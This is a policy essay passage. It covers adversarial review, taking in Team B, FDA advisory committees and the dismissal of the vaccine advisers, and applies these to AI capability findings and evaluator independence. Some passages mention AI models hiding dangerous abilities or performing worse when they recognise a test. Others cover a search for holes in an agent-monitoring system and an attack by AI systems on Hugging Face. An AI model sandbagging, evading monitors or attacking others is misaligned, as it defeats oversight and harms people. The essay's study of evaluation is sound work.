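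The exercise leaked, and the public was arguing about Team B's conclusions before the A Team had finished its reply. On December 2, Pipes told the team he would urge the board to give the report as large an audience as possible. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team's work. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the official estimate December 21, and the New York Times reported on the exercise on December 26. The next day, a White House aide called to ask about the report. In the CIA's *NSC Staff Inquiry About the "Pipes Report"* (1976), the official who took the call noted that the full package would probably not be ready until February. According to the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977), the A Team was still writing its comments on January 12, and the panel of senior officials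 had yet to meet.

Nobody established who leaked the material. The committee said the leaks had put it before the public in a "garbled and one-sided form", and it rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees. It recommended that outside reviews continue, with more broadly representative groups and stricter monitoring. It did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

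### Should dissenters be chosen to dissent?

Senator Daniel Moynihan, in separate views attached to the committee's report, thought the complaint about one-sidedness overlooked the exercise's purpose. It was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to him to choose people who had disagreed with them. Similarly, he suggested, a review in the early 1960s of the supposed "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist, might have called for analysts who had doubted the gap. Moynihan valued competition because committees drift toward consensus, and competition forces them to face the weak points in arguments they have grown used to. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel unrepresentative.

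Senator Malcolm Wallop went further, arguing that it was logically impossible to compare two estimates without asking which was closer to the truth, because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. By his account, the agencies had first said that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that they were unlikely to exceed the American number substantially, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. The agencies had abandoned each judgement as the Soviet force grew, and he thought this record justified the direction of Team B's criticism. He also objected that the committee, while claiming to avoid matters of substance, had left the impression that Pipes's team was a band of zealots who had benefited from the leaks.

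In their defence, Pipes and his colleagues wrote in the report that they had made every effort to look at the evidence objectively, though they admitted that twelve weeks was too short. They said they had gone back over old estimates because the same flaws kept appearing even when different people did the drafting. They also recommended that outsiders repeat the exercise, perhaps every two years at first, with a different team each time. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a sympathetic modern introduction with excerpts, argues that some of the faults the team identified still affect US assessments. Its excerpt of the opening remarks omits the sentence about how the members were selected, the point critics object to most.

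Hart saw the exercise as "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He concluded from the board's correspondence that some of its members cared more about changing the estimate's conclusions than about improving its quality. He pointed out that the estimating process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department did. He thought that bringing in outsiders with known opinions had intimidated analysts whose opinions were more balanced.

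Carver's memo partly supports Hart, since it shows that an official was worried about the board's purpose before the exercise began. But Carver also called Galvin "an eminently decent person trying to do a very serious job". The obvious sponsor for an opposing team is someone who believes the finding is wrong, so the board's motives matter less than its powers. The board asked for the review and then took an active role in choosing the members, and Galvin approved the wider remit. Moynihan was right that the team needed doubters, but that doesn't explain why they all had to doubt in the same direction.

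### Checking the record

Wallop and Moynihan both wanted to judge the two sides by their accuracy, which later evidence makes possible. Team B's clearest forecast was that the Soviets would have built perhaps 500 Backfires, a new bomber, by early 1984. In *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, an opinion article, Cahn, a former arms-control official in the Carter administration, gives the number in 1984 as 235. Team B used its forecast partly to support a conclusion about Soviet intentions. It argued that the Soviets would not need so many Backfires for targets near their borders, which suggested a role against the United States. The report also gave evidence against such a role, including the small Soviet fleet of refuelling aircraft and limited refuelling practice.

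The missile team's result is more troubling because it came from the part of the exercise that went well. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land. Before the exercise, US intelligence put that radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Estimates after 1976 generally used about 400 metres. Using Soviet archives, Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the true figure was 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision made the error worse.

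Podvig notes that this revision alone did not greatly change the estimated threat. The agencies also overestimated the next generation of missiles, and by 1981 they believed that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80% of America's land-based missile silos. He calculates that the Soviets barely had that ability in 1991. Courteous, expert debate had not corrected the original error, probably because neither side had the missing guidance data. A team in that position should argue for a wider range instead of moving the best estimate towards its own suspicion.

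The air-defence team seems to have erred in the same direction. Cahn quotes a later study in which Congress's auditors found that US officials had overestimated the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defences against existing American bombers.

### When nothing turns up

American missile submarines were safe only as long as the Soviets could not find them. The official 1975 estimate was that the Soviets had little potential to find them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had spent heavily on research into detection methods that do not rely on sound. The team wrote that it was "difficult to understand" why the Soviets had not yet deployed a system, and suggested that they might in fact have done so. Cahn reports that the auditors later found no such technology, even in prospect.

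The heavy spending was a fair reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that a Soviet system existed, but Team B reasoned backwards when it counted the lack of results as a further reason for alarm. A search that finds nothing should lower that estimate, just as a passed test lowers the estimated chance that an AI model is dangerous. If the Soviets could hide a system perfectly, the estimate should stay the same, but it should not rise.

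The rest of that passage was better. The agencies had made a firm ten-year forecast while admitting that they knew little about the direction of Soviet research. Team B said that the chance of Soviet success was not zero and asked for a thorough review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality". Team B's criticism would have been sound if it had stopped there.

An opposing team could easily make the same mistake with AI. It might spend weeks trying and failing to get a model to design a dangerous sequence, then argue that such a capable model must be hiding the ability. The team could reasonably say that its search was too short, or show that the model performs worse when it seems to recognise a test. Without evidence of that kind, a failed search counts in the developer's favour, though perhaps only slightly.

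### Soviet intentions and the agencies' own errors

Team B's largest claim, that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, is harder to check. Podvig took most of his technical data from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. He concluded from published works and interviews with former officials that in about 1970, after a fierce internal debate, the leadership chose a force that could retaliate after an attack. The Soviets then invested heavily in stronger silos, mobile missiles and warning systems. They developed guided warheads that would have greatly improved accuracy, but did not put them on any missile deployed in the late 1970s or early 1980s. Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War also denied that their country had sought the ability to strike first.

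This evidence counts strongly against Team B, but it can't show what Soviet leaders would have done with a large advantage. Podvig himself says that the Soviet programmes were not benign. Team B took hardened command posts as clear evidence of a wish to fight a nuclear war, while Podvig treats hardening as a sign that the Soviets wanted to be able to retaliate. Hardening fits both explanations. Missile accuracy is a better test, because a country planning to destroy its opponent's silos would probably make it a priority.

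The agencies had made serious errors of their own. In 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Team B took the new figures as further evidence that the Soviet Union gave its military priority in allocating resources. Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, told President Ford that the agency had underestimated the spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that the new estimate did not mean Soviet forces were any stronger.

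The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft by staff who had reviewed estimates since 1960, criticised both Team B and the estimates. It described Team B's view as "asserted, not documented" and called the charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic. But it upheld the charge of mirror-imaging and agreed that the estimates of the late 1960s had wrongly minimised the coming growth in Soviet missiles. The reviewers attributed this error to analysts' concentration on what the Soviets were building at the time, and found it hard to accept that the analysts had been colluding with policymakers. They also found that only about half of the comparisons between US and Soviet strength in several recent estimates had reasonable support.

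By the time Team B met, however, the agencies were no longer underestimating the number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles. According to a 1989 CIA review cited by Podvig, the 1974 estimate projected about 7,000 to 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Podvig's table of deployed missiles implies roughly 6,100 to 6,500 in 1985, depending on how one counts warheads that could not aim at separate targets. Wallop's history of underestimates was fair for the 1960s, but by 1976 it was a poor guide to whether the next estimate would be too high or too low.

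### Composing an opposing team for AI

A regulator should begin with narrow technical questions and consider giving each its own team. For Claude Mythos 5.1, one team could test how the RNA scores change with a larger budget, and another could examine the crop-disease exercise. If a broad question is unavoidable, such as whether a shortage of specialists holds back weapons programmes, the team should first write down what it would expect to see if each possible answer were true. That would discourage it from treating every fact as support for its view, as Team B tended to do.

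The team should include sincere doubters, but they should doubt different things. One member might distrust the threat model, another the elicitation and a third the grading. At least one should think the finding is probably right but poorly supported, which was the position of the LessWrong critique of Mythos 5.1. The regulator can collect nominations from several sources, including the developer's critics, but should make the appointments itself. It should publish what each member had said about the finding beforehand. Members who disagree with the team's report should be free to add their own statements, so that readers can see an argument like the one between Graham and Vogt.

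Someone other than the person who demanded the review should keep the team to its remit. An official from the regulator could attend the meetings and keep minutes. Any change to the questions should be in writing, with a copy to the developer. If the team finds a serious problem outside its questions, it can describe the problem in an annex after answering them. The regulator should publish the team's report and the developer's reply together, on a date set in advance.

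The two sides need people of similar standing. In 1976 the opposing team had more prestige, but a small group of academics facing a large AI company may have less. Each side should send someone who did the technical work and someone senior enough to concede a point. Exchanging written arguments before any meeting would also reduce the advantage of eloquent speakers.

Finally, both sides should state predictions as probabilities before anyone runs a test. For example, the opposing team might say there is a 70% chance that Mythos 5.1, given a much larger budget, will beat the best human on the RNA task at least twice in eight attempts, while the developer says 20%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

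| Result | Opposing team's score | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| The model does not succeed | 0.49 | 0.04 |

One result proves little, because a sensible forecaster will sometimes be unlucky. Over twenty or thirty predictions, a regulator could see whether a team habitually exaggerates risks or a developer habitually understates them. Team B's forecast of "perhaps 500" bombers by early 1984 could at least be checked, but a range and a probability would have made it more useful. Team B wanted major estimates to include a review of past ones, written by analysts who had not produced them. A regulator should keep a similar record for opposing teams as well as developers, and consult it before reappointing team members.

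## Choosing the judges: FDA advisory committees and conflict-of-interest rules

An opposing team can be openly partisan because separate judges decide which of its objections matter. Judges are harder to choose because they need to understand the evidence without having a stake in it. The aspartame board took its members from lists the parties drew up, but the FDA convened such a board only twice. The agency's advisory committees have a much longer record. Researchers have counted members' votes and financial ties, and checked how often the agency took the committees' advice.

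### A committee meeting from start to finish

Before an advisory committee meets to discuss a new drug, the company seeking approval, which the FDA calls the sponsor, writes a briefing document arguing that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA's reviewers write a separate one. The sponsor hands over results for individual patients, so FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis or try a different one rather than rely on the sponsor's summary. The agency usually publishes both documents at least two working days before the meeting.

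The meeting opens with a statement about members' financial interests. The sponsor presents its case, the reviewers present theirs, and the members question both. The public then has at least an hour to speak. Many speakers are patients who want the drug, and the chair asks speakers to disclose any payment from the sponsor. Afterwards the committee discusses the FDA's questions and votes on some of them. Members vote at the same time so that nobody can follow an influential colleague, and then explain their votes one at a time. An industry representative may join the discussion but has no vote.

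This process is partly adversarial. Two groups with the same data can give rival interpretations in public, and the sponsor's scientists have to answer experts who don't work for the sponsor. But the FDA's reviewers are there to reach the right decision, not to oppose the sponsor, and they may well agree with it. The two sides do not cross-examine each other, and outside critics get a few minutes each and no access to the patient data. This resembles pairing an advocate with a neutral attorney, as in the experiment by Lind and colleagues, where the evidence tilted towards the advocate. The reviewers' access to raw data probably corrects much of that tilt, but few outside reviewers of AI findings have comparable access.

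### How often the agency follows the vote

The FDA chooses the members of its advisory committees, writes their questions and makes the final decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* that the agency departed from 22% of the committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

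*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the FDA's action matched 88% of drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. These figures make the agency look more lenient than Zhang's do. The difference may arise partly because Daval and colleagues counted decisions up to late 2022, by which time some sponsors could have returned with better evidence.

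A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that committees have much influence. Members read the FDA reviewers' briefing before they vote, so the committee may sometimes be following the agency. The FDA can also decide not to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee, although a 2007 law requires it to explain why, and it has increasingly done this. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021.

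### Aducanumab

The review of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, shows how much the procedure depends on the reviewers' independence. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of identical design because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. FDA officials worked closely with Biogen to interpret the results, and together they wrote a joint briefing document for the November 2020 committee meeting instead of the usual separate ones. The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, though an agency statistician wrote a dissent.

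The committee had to supply most of the opposition itself. The FDA asked whether the favourable trial, considered alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The agency also asked whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else the members had heard. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

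In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for a reason it had not asked the committee to consider. The drug clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients. At the committee meeting, officials had said they were not using amyloid in that way. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote Daval's study. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely restricted coverage to patients in trials. A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities", and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

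The FDA was entitled to overrule its advisers, but it should have asked them about the reason it eventually used. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a panel concludes that the evidence does not show that a model is below CB-2, and the regulator allows the release anyway because it trusts the developer's safeguards. The panel should have had a chance to examine the safeguards too.

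The conflict rules had also excluded a well-informed critic. David Knopman, a neurologist on the committee, had co-written a sceptical analysis of Biogen's results, but he could not take part in the meeting because he had been an investigator in the aducanumab trials. He was another of the three who resigned.

### The rules on members' interests

Committee members count as temporary federal employees, so section 208 of the federal criminal code applies to them. It forbids employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. Before each meeting, members report their shares, consulting work, research grants and other ties to the sponsor and its competitors. The FDA can exclude a member with a disqualifying tie, or grant a conflict-of-interest waiver that lets the member serve if the agency's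 need for their expertise outweighs the risk.

In 2005 a joint FDA advisory committee voted narrowly that two painkillers linked to heart attacks, Vioxx and Bextra, could be sold. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 voters had ties to the makers of such drugs, and that those ten had voted nine to one for each product. Without their votes, Bextra would have lost by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8.

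Congress tightened the rules in 2007. The FDA could grant a waiver only if the committee would otherwise lack essential expertise, and it had to publish each waiver before the meeting. It also had to reduce its rate of waivers every year until 2012. The agency complained that it was struggling to fill seats. In 2012 Congress removed the cap on the waiver rate and the stricter test for granting waivers, but still required the FDA to publish them.

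Reported conflicts did not return to their old level, at least among vaccine experts. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, examined 86 meetings of the FDA's vaccine committee. On average, 9.1% of the voters at a meeting had a reported conflict in 2000–2007, compared with 1.9% in 2016–2024. But this greater independence meant excluding about 8% of the committee's members from a typical meeting in the later period.

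### What financial ties do to votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but the FDA excluded only about 1% of members. The researchers recounted the votes on particular products at 76 meetings, leaving out everyone with a conflict. This generally made the margins less favourable to the drug under review, but it never reversed the majority.

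Conflicted members can change the outcome when enough of them sit on a divided committee, as in the painkiller vote a year after the study period. Recounting without their votes also misses any effect they had on how others voted by persuading them during the discussion.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) has a more useful result for choosing judges. It covers nearly 1,400 voting members from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had about five times the odds. If a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the drug, the chances for these two groups are 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant tendency to favour the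 sponsor.

An adviser with several clients may be freer to disappoint one of them. Companies may also recruit advisers who already believe in the product, in which case the payment reveals a bias but didn't cause it. Either way, a regulator choosing judges has reason to avoid advisers who work for only one company.

Disclosure before a meeting can't reveal payments that come later. In an investigation for *Science* in 2018, the journalist Charles Piller traced 107 doctors who had voted on drugs that the FDA later approved. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. Companies naturally hire leading specialists, and much of the money paid for research, so the payments don't prove a bargain. But a member who expects such work has a reason to please the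 company, and section 208 covers that expectation only if the two are already negotiating a job or have arranged one.

### Committees since 2025

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would stop seating drug company employees on its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. Industry representatives had no vote, so the policy mainly affected what members heard. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from meetings about individual drugs. He argued that these meetings had become less necessary because the agency was publishing its rejection letters.

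Such meetings have nevertheless continued. The FDA's committee on gene therapies voted in 2026 on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from a society of regulatory professionals. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began searching nationwide for scientific members and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies.

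The agency has also held "expert panels" outside the committee system, where the usual rules on balance, disclosure and public comment do not apply. Most speakers at a July 2025 panel on antidepressants in pregnancy stressed the drugs' risks, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called it "alarmingly unbalanced". A panel that month on hormone treatment for menopause leaned towards wider use. In November the FDA announced, without consulting an advisory committee, that it would remove most of the treatment's strongest warnings. The decision may have been right, but nobody at the panel had been assigned to argue against wider use.

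Formal committees can be lopsided too. In July 2026 an FDA panel considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported on the membership at least two weeks beforehand, and RAPS noted that FDA staff had raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite what Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described as a lack of substantive evidence of benefit and safety. Because the vote was close, the choice of a few members may have decided the result.

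### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a separate agency from the FDA, on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations help determine what insurers must cover. The case tests whether conflict rules can justify replacing a whole panel.

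The main reason Kennedy gave for the change was to avoid conflicts of interest. He presented it this way in *HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), and in a statement quoted by Good Morning America he said that the public needed science "insulated from conflicts of interest". The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee* reported that Kennedy's department also objected that it could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

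The evidence for the first reason is weak. Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict at the committee's meetings fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Since 2016, fewer than 1% reported consulting fees, shares or other personal income from vaccine makers, and most of the remaining ties were research grants. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, only one of the 17 had reported a potential conflict. She had run vaccine trials and took no part in discussions or decisions on vaccines related to her research.

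Kennedy had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. Kanter and colleagues trace the claim to a 2000 congressional report about a single vaccine, while Think Global Health traces it to a 2009 audit of omissions on disclosure forms from all of the CDC's advisory bodies. Either way, the figure was at least 16 years old and did not describe the people he dismissed.

These figures come from members' own reports, so undisclosed ties could exist. Members may also have listed ties that the government would not have counted as conflicts, as the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* explains. Kennedy could reasonably have ordered an audit of the 17 members' disclosures and removed any members found to have hidden payments.

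The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, a federal judge found that they were likely to win (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He based his ruling on the choice of replacement members. A federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they perform, and the committee's own charter requires expertise in areas such as vaccine research or immunisation practice. Even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Some of the others were accomplished in different fields, including psychiatry, heart disease and operations management.

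Murphy also criticised how the department had chosen them. Selection had previously taken about two years, with open applications, letters of recommendation and review by a steering committee. This time it took less than four months, and Kennedy named the first new members two days after dismissing the old ones. Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, leaving only the two newest members, whose qualifications he had assumed but not examined. He thought the process had tainted the whole committee, so the 13 included four people he had not found unqualified. He did not rule on whether Kennedy had exercised undue influence.

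Woodward and Zorn (2026) warned in the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that the order was a template for "judicial credentialing" of advisers throughout government. They argued that a court should at most suspend enough appointments to cure the imbalance and leave the rest to the agency. That argument has some force, since a judge reading short biographies is not well placed to assess scientists. At the October 6 hearing, the appeal court's chief judge said that the order did not explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

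Conflict-of-interest rules were a poor justification for Kennedy's purge. They apply to a particular person's part in a particular decision, and the usual remedy is recusal. They could justify clearing out a panel only if most of its members had disqualifying conflicts on most of its business, and the available evidence suggests that almost none did. The department's second reason is more candid. An elected government has a fair claim to choose some of its advisers, but staggered terms would meet that claim without a purge. Think Global Health reports that some of the new appointees had been paid witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine makers. Such payments can also bias a judge, and a rule that covers only ties to manufacturers will miss them.

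### Judges for capability findings

Murphy's point about qualifications applies to AI. A panel of eminent computer scientists would be badly equipped to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace a weapons specialist. The regulator should list the expertise that the questions require before it considers candidates. For the CB-2 finding, that would include virology, chemistry, elicitation, the history of weapons programmes and the statistics of small samples. Kantrowitz's rule, by contrast, is that judges should come from neighbouring fields. A panel of seven could combine the two approaches, with perhaps four specialists and three good scientists from nearby fields.

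*Federal Advisory Committees*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that conflict rules must be weighed against the loss of highly specialised knowledge. Pham-Kanter's ratios give a rough idea of this trade-off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's finding is unsupported and that a specialist without ties has an 80% chance of voting against it, compared with 65% for a capable outsider. Dividing the specialist's odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5 and by 5 gives the other two rows.

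| Judge | Chance of voting against an unsupported finding |
|---|---|
| Specialist without ties | 80% |
| Specialist with ties only to the developer | 73% |
| Outsider without ties | 65% |
| Specialist who sits on an advisory board only for the developer | 44% |

On these numbers, a specialist with an ordinary tie is a better judge than the outsider, while the developer's exclusive adviser is much worse. The ratios come from votes on drugs and may not hold for AI. The table also leaves out public trust, which a conflicted judge can damage even by voting correctly. A less risky way to use conflicted experts is to have them explain the evidence and answer the panel's questions in public, then leave before it deliberates. If the FDA had heard from Knopman this way, its committee could have used his knowledge without giving him a vote.

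Most of the disclosure rules could apply to AI reviews with small changes. Candidates should report any shares in the developer or its competitors, any employment, consulting or research money from them, and any pay for opposing AI companies. The regulator should publish any waiver before the hearing, with the reason for it and the names of the people without conflicts it approached first. Many experienced evaluators have some tie to a developer, so a total ban could leave few specialists to appoint.

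Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about people with several clients is less likely to hold for AI. A drug company often gains when a committee rejects a competitor's product, so ties to both may roughly cancel out. AI developers compete too, but a strict reading of a capability threshold for one company would probably become the standard for the others. Someone who consults for three of them could therefore favour leniency towards all three.

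Judges should also agree not to take money from the developer, or from its direct competitors, for a fixed period afterwards. Two years seems reasonable, provided the regulator pays them properly in the meantime. A longer ban would discourage the researchers most likely to move to an AI company next, who often know how to test a model.

Finally, the rules should protect the panel from whoever appoints it. Members should serve fixed, overlapping terms, and the regulator should be able to remove a member early only for a stated reason that the member has a chance to answer. Substitutes chosen in advance would let the panel keep working if a court ruling or a scandal forced out several members at once. If the regulator rejects the panel's conclusion, it should publish its reasons. If those reasons depend on a question the panel never considered, the regulator should ask the panel that question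 before deciding.

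## Finding and paying independent counter-experts on frontier AI

Good scientists from neighbouring fields can help judge a dispute about a capability finding, but few of them could get the best performance from a frontier model on the RNA task. An opposing team needs people who can, and they should also be independent of the developer. Such counter-experts are rare because testers usually learn their skills on models that a developer has let them use.

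### How many people a regulator needs

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews with staff. Narrower jobs take less. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks, or six person-weeks in total, looking for holes in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

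The number of reviews depends on how often developers release major models. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. At that pace, a developer releases four to six major models a year. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, while eight companies had published frontier safety policies by February 2025. Each release may also involve separate findings on biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

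| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Findings reviewed per release | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person-weeks per finding | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| Person-weeks per year | 96 | 900 | 4,032 |
| Full-time people, at 40 working weeks each | 2 | 23 | 101 |

The low and high totals are both unlikely, since either would require every input to be at its limit. Ten to fifty people seems a reasonable guess.

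The supply is no easier to estimate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counted twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that study AI systems from outside. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that does not mainly test models. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, lists 25 technical staff and placed a team of six inside Anthropic. If between five and ten organisations can test frontier models well, each has 10 to 25 technical staff, and a quarter of those staff are free for outside reviews at any time, then between 12 and 63 people are available. Eight organisations with 15 technical staff each would provide 30. Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, and academics would add to the total.

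The middle figures give about 30 people for 23 jobs. But if a regulator had to exclude half of them because of ties to developers, about 15 would remain. These totals also don't show shortages in particular fields. Few of the 30 would know enough virology to challenge the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, and SecureBio, an obvious place to look for people who do, already works with Anthropic as an evaluator.

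A regulator would need fewer people if it reviewed only the findings closest to a threshold. Two full reviews a year for each of six developers, at 28 person-weeks each, would take about eight people. The reviews would still have to start before release, because an eleven-week review that begins on release day would end at about the time the next model comes out.

Demand for independent AI experts will probably grow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, which would draw on many of the same people.

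The amount of money needed is a smaller obstacle than where it comes from and what other ties come with it. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, 23 people would cost about $12 million and 101 people about $50 million, excluding computing. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Less than a year earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. METR can also afford base salaries that it describes as competitive with those at top AI companies.

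### The ties between evaluators and developers

People move between AI companies and evaluators. In its progress report, METR welcomed a senior economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that he is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, and that the report's conflict checklist does not mention his recent employment there. The prospect of a job can also create a conflict of interest. During the assessment of Anthropic, one member of METR's team was discussing a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

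An evaluator's staff may also hold shares in a developer, or a developer may hold shares in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic does, one of OpenAI's assessors answers partly to a competitor.

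Other financial ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main source of non-profit money for work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. It funded the organisation that METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars.

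Many of the people involved know each other socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended.

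Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer still needs the developer to invite it back. METR acknowledged in its assessment of Anthropic that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Under the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes held by the developer's competitors. Evaluators also report on a checklist whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR's staff contributed to the standard, and METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce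 were early users.

On September 18, 2026, the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
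2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by lawsuits or by cutting funding.
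5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations.

The letter does not forbid developers from paying their evaluators. Under Anthropic's similar test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm such as Accenture could take Anthropic's money and still meet that test, but a ten-person laboratory probably could not, because it would depend more on a single client.

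Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1. The employment question covers only current jobs, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. The clause on control covers the developer under review but not its competitors. American heart-disease associations treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and let people with such ties join the discussion but not vote. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

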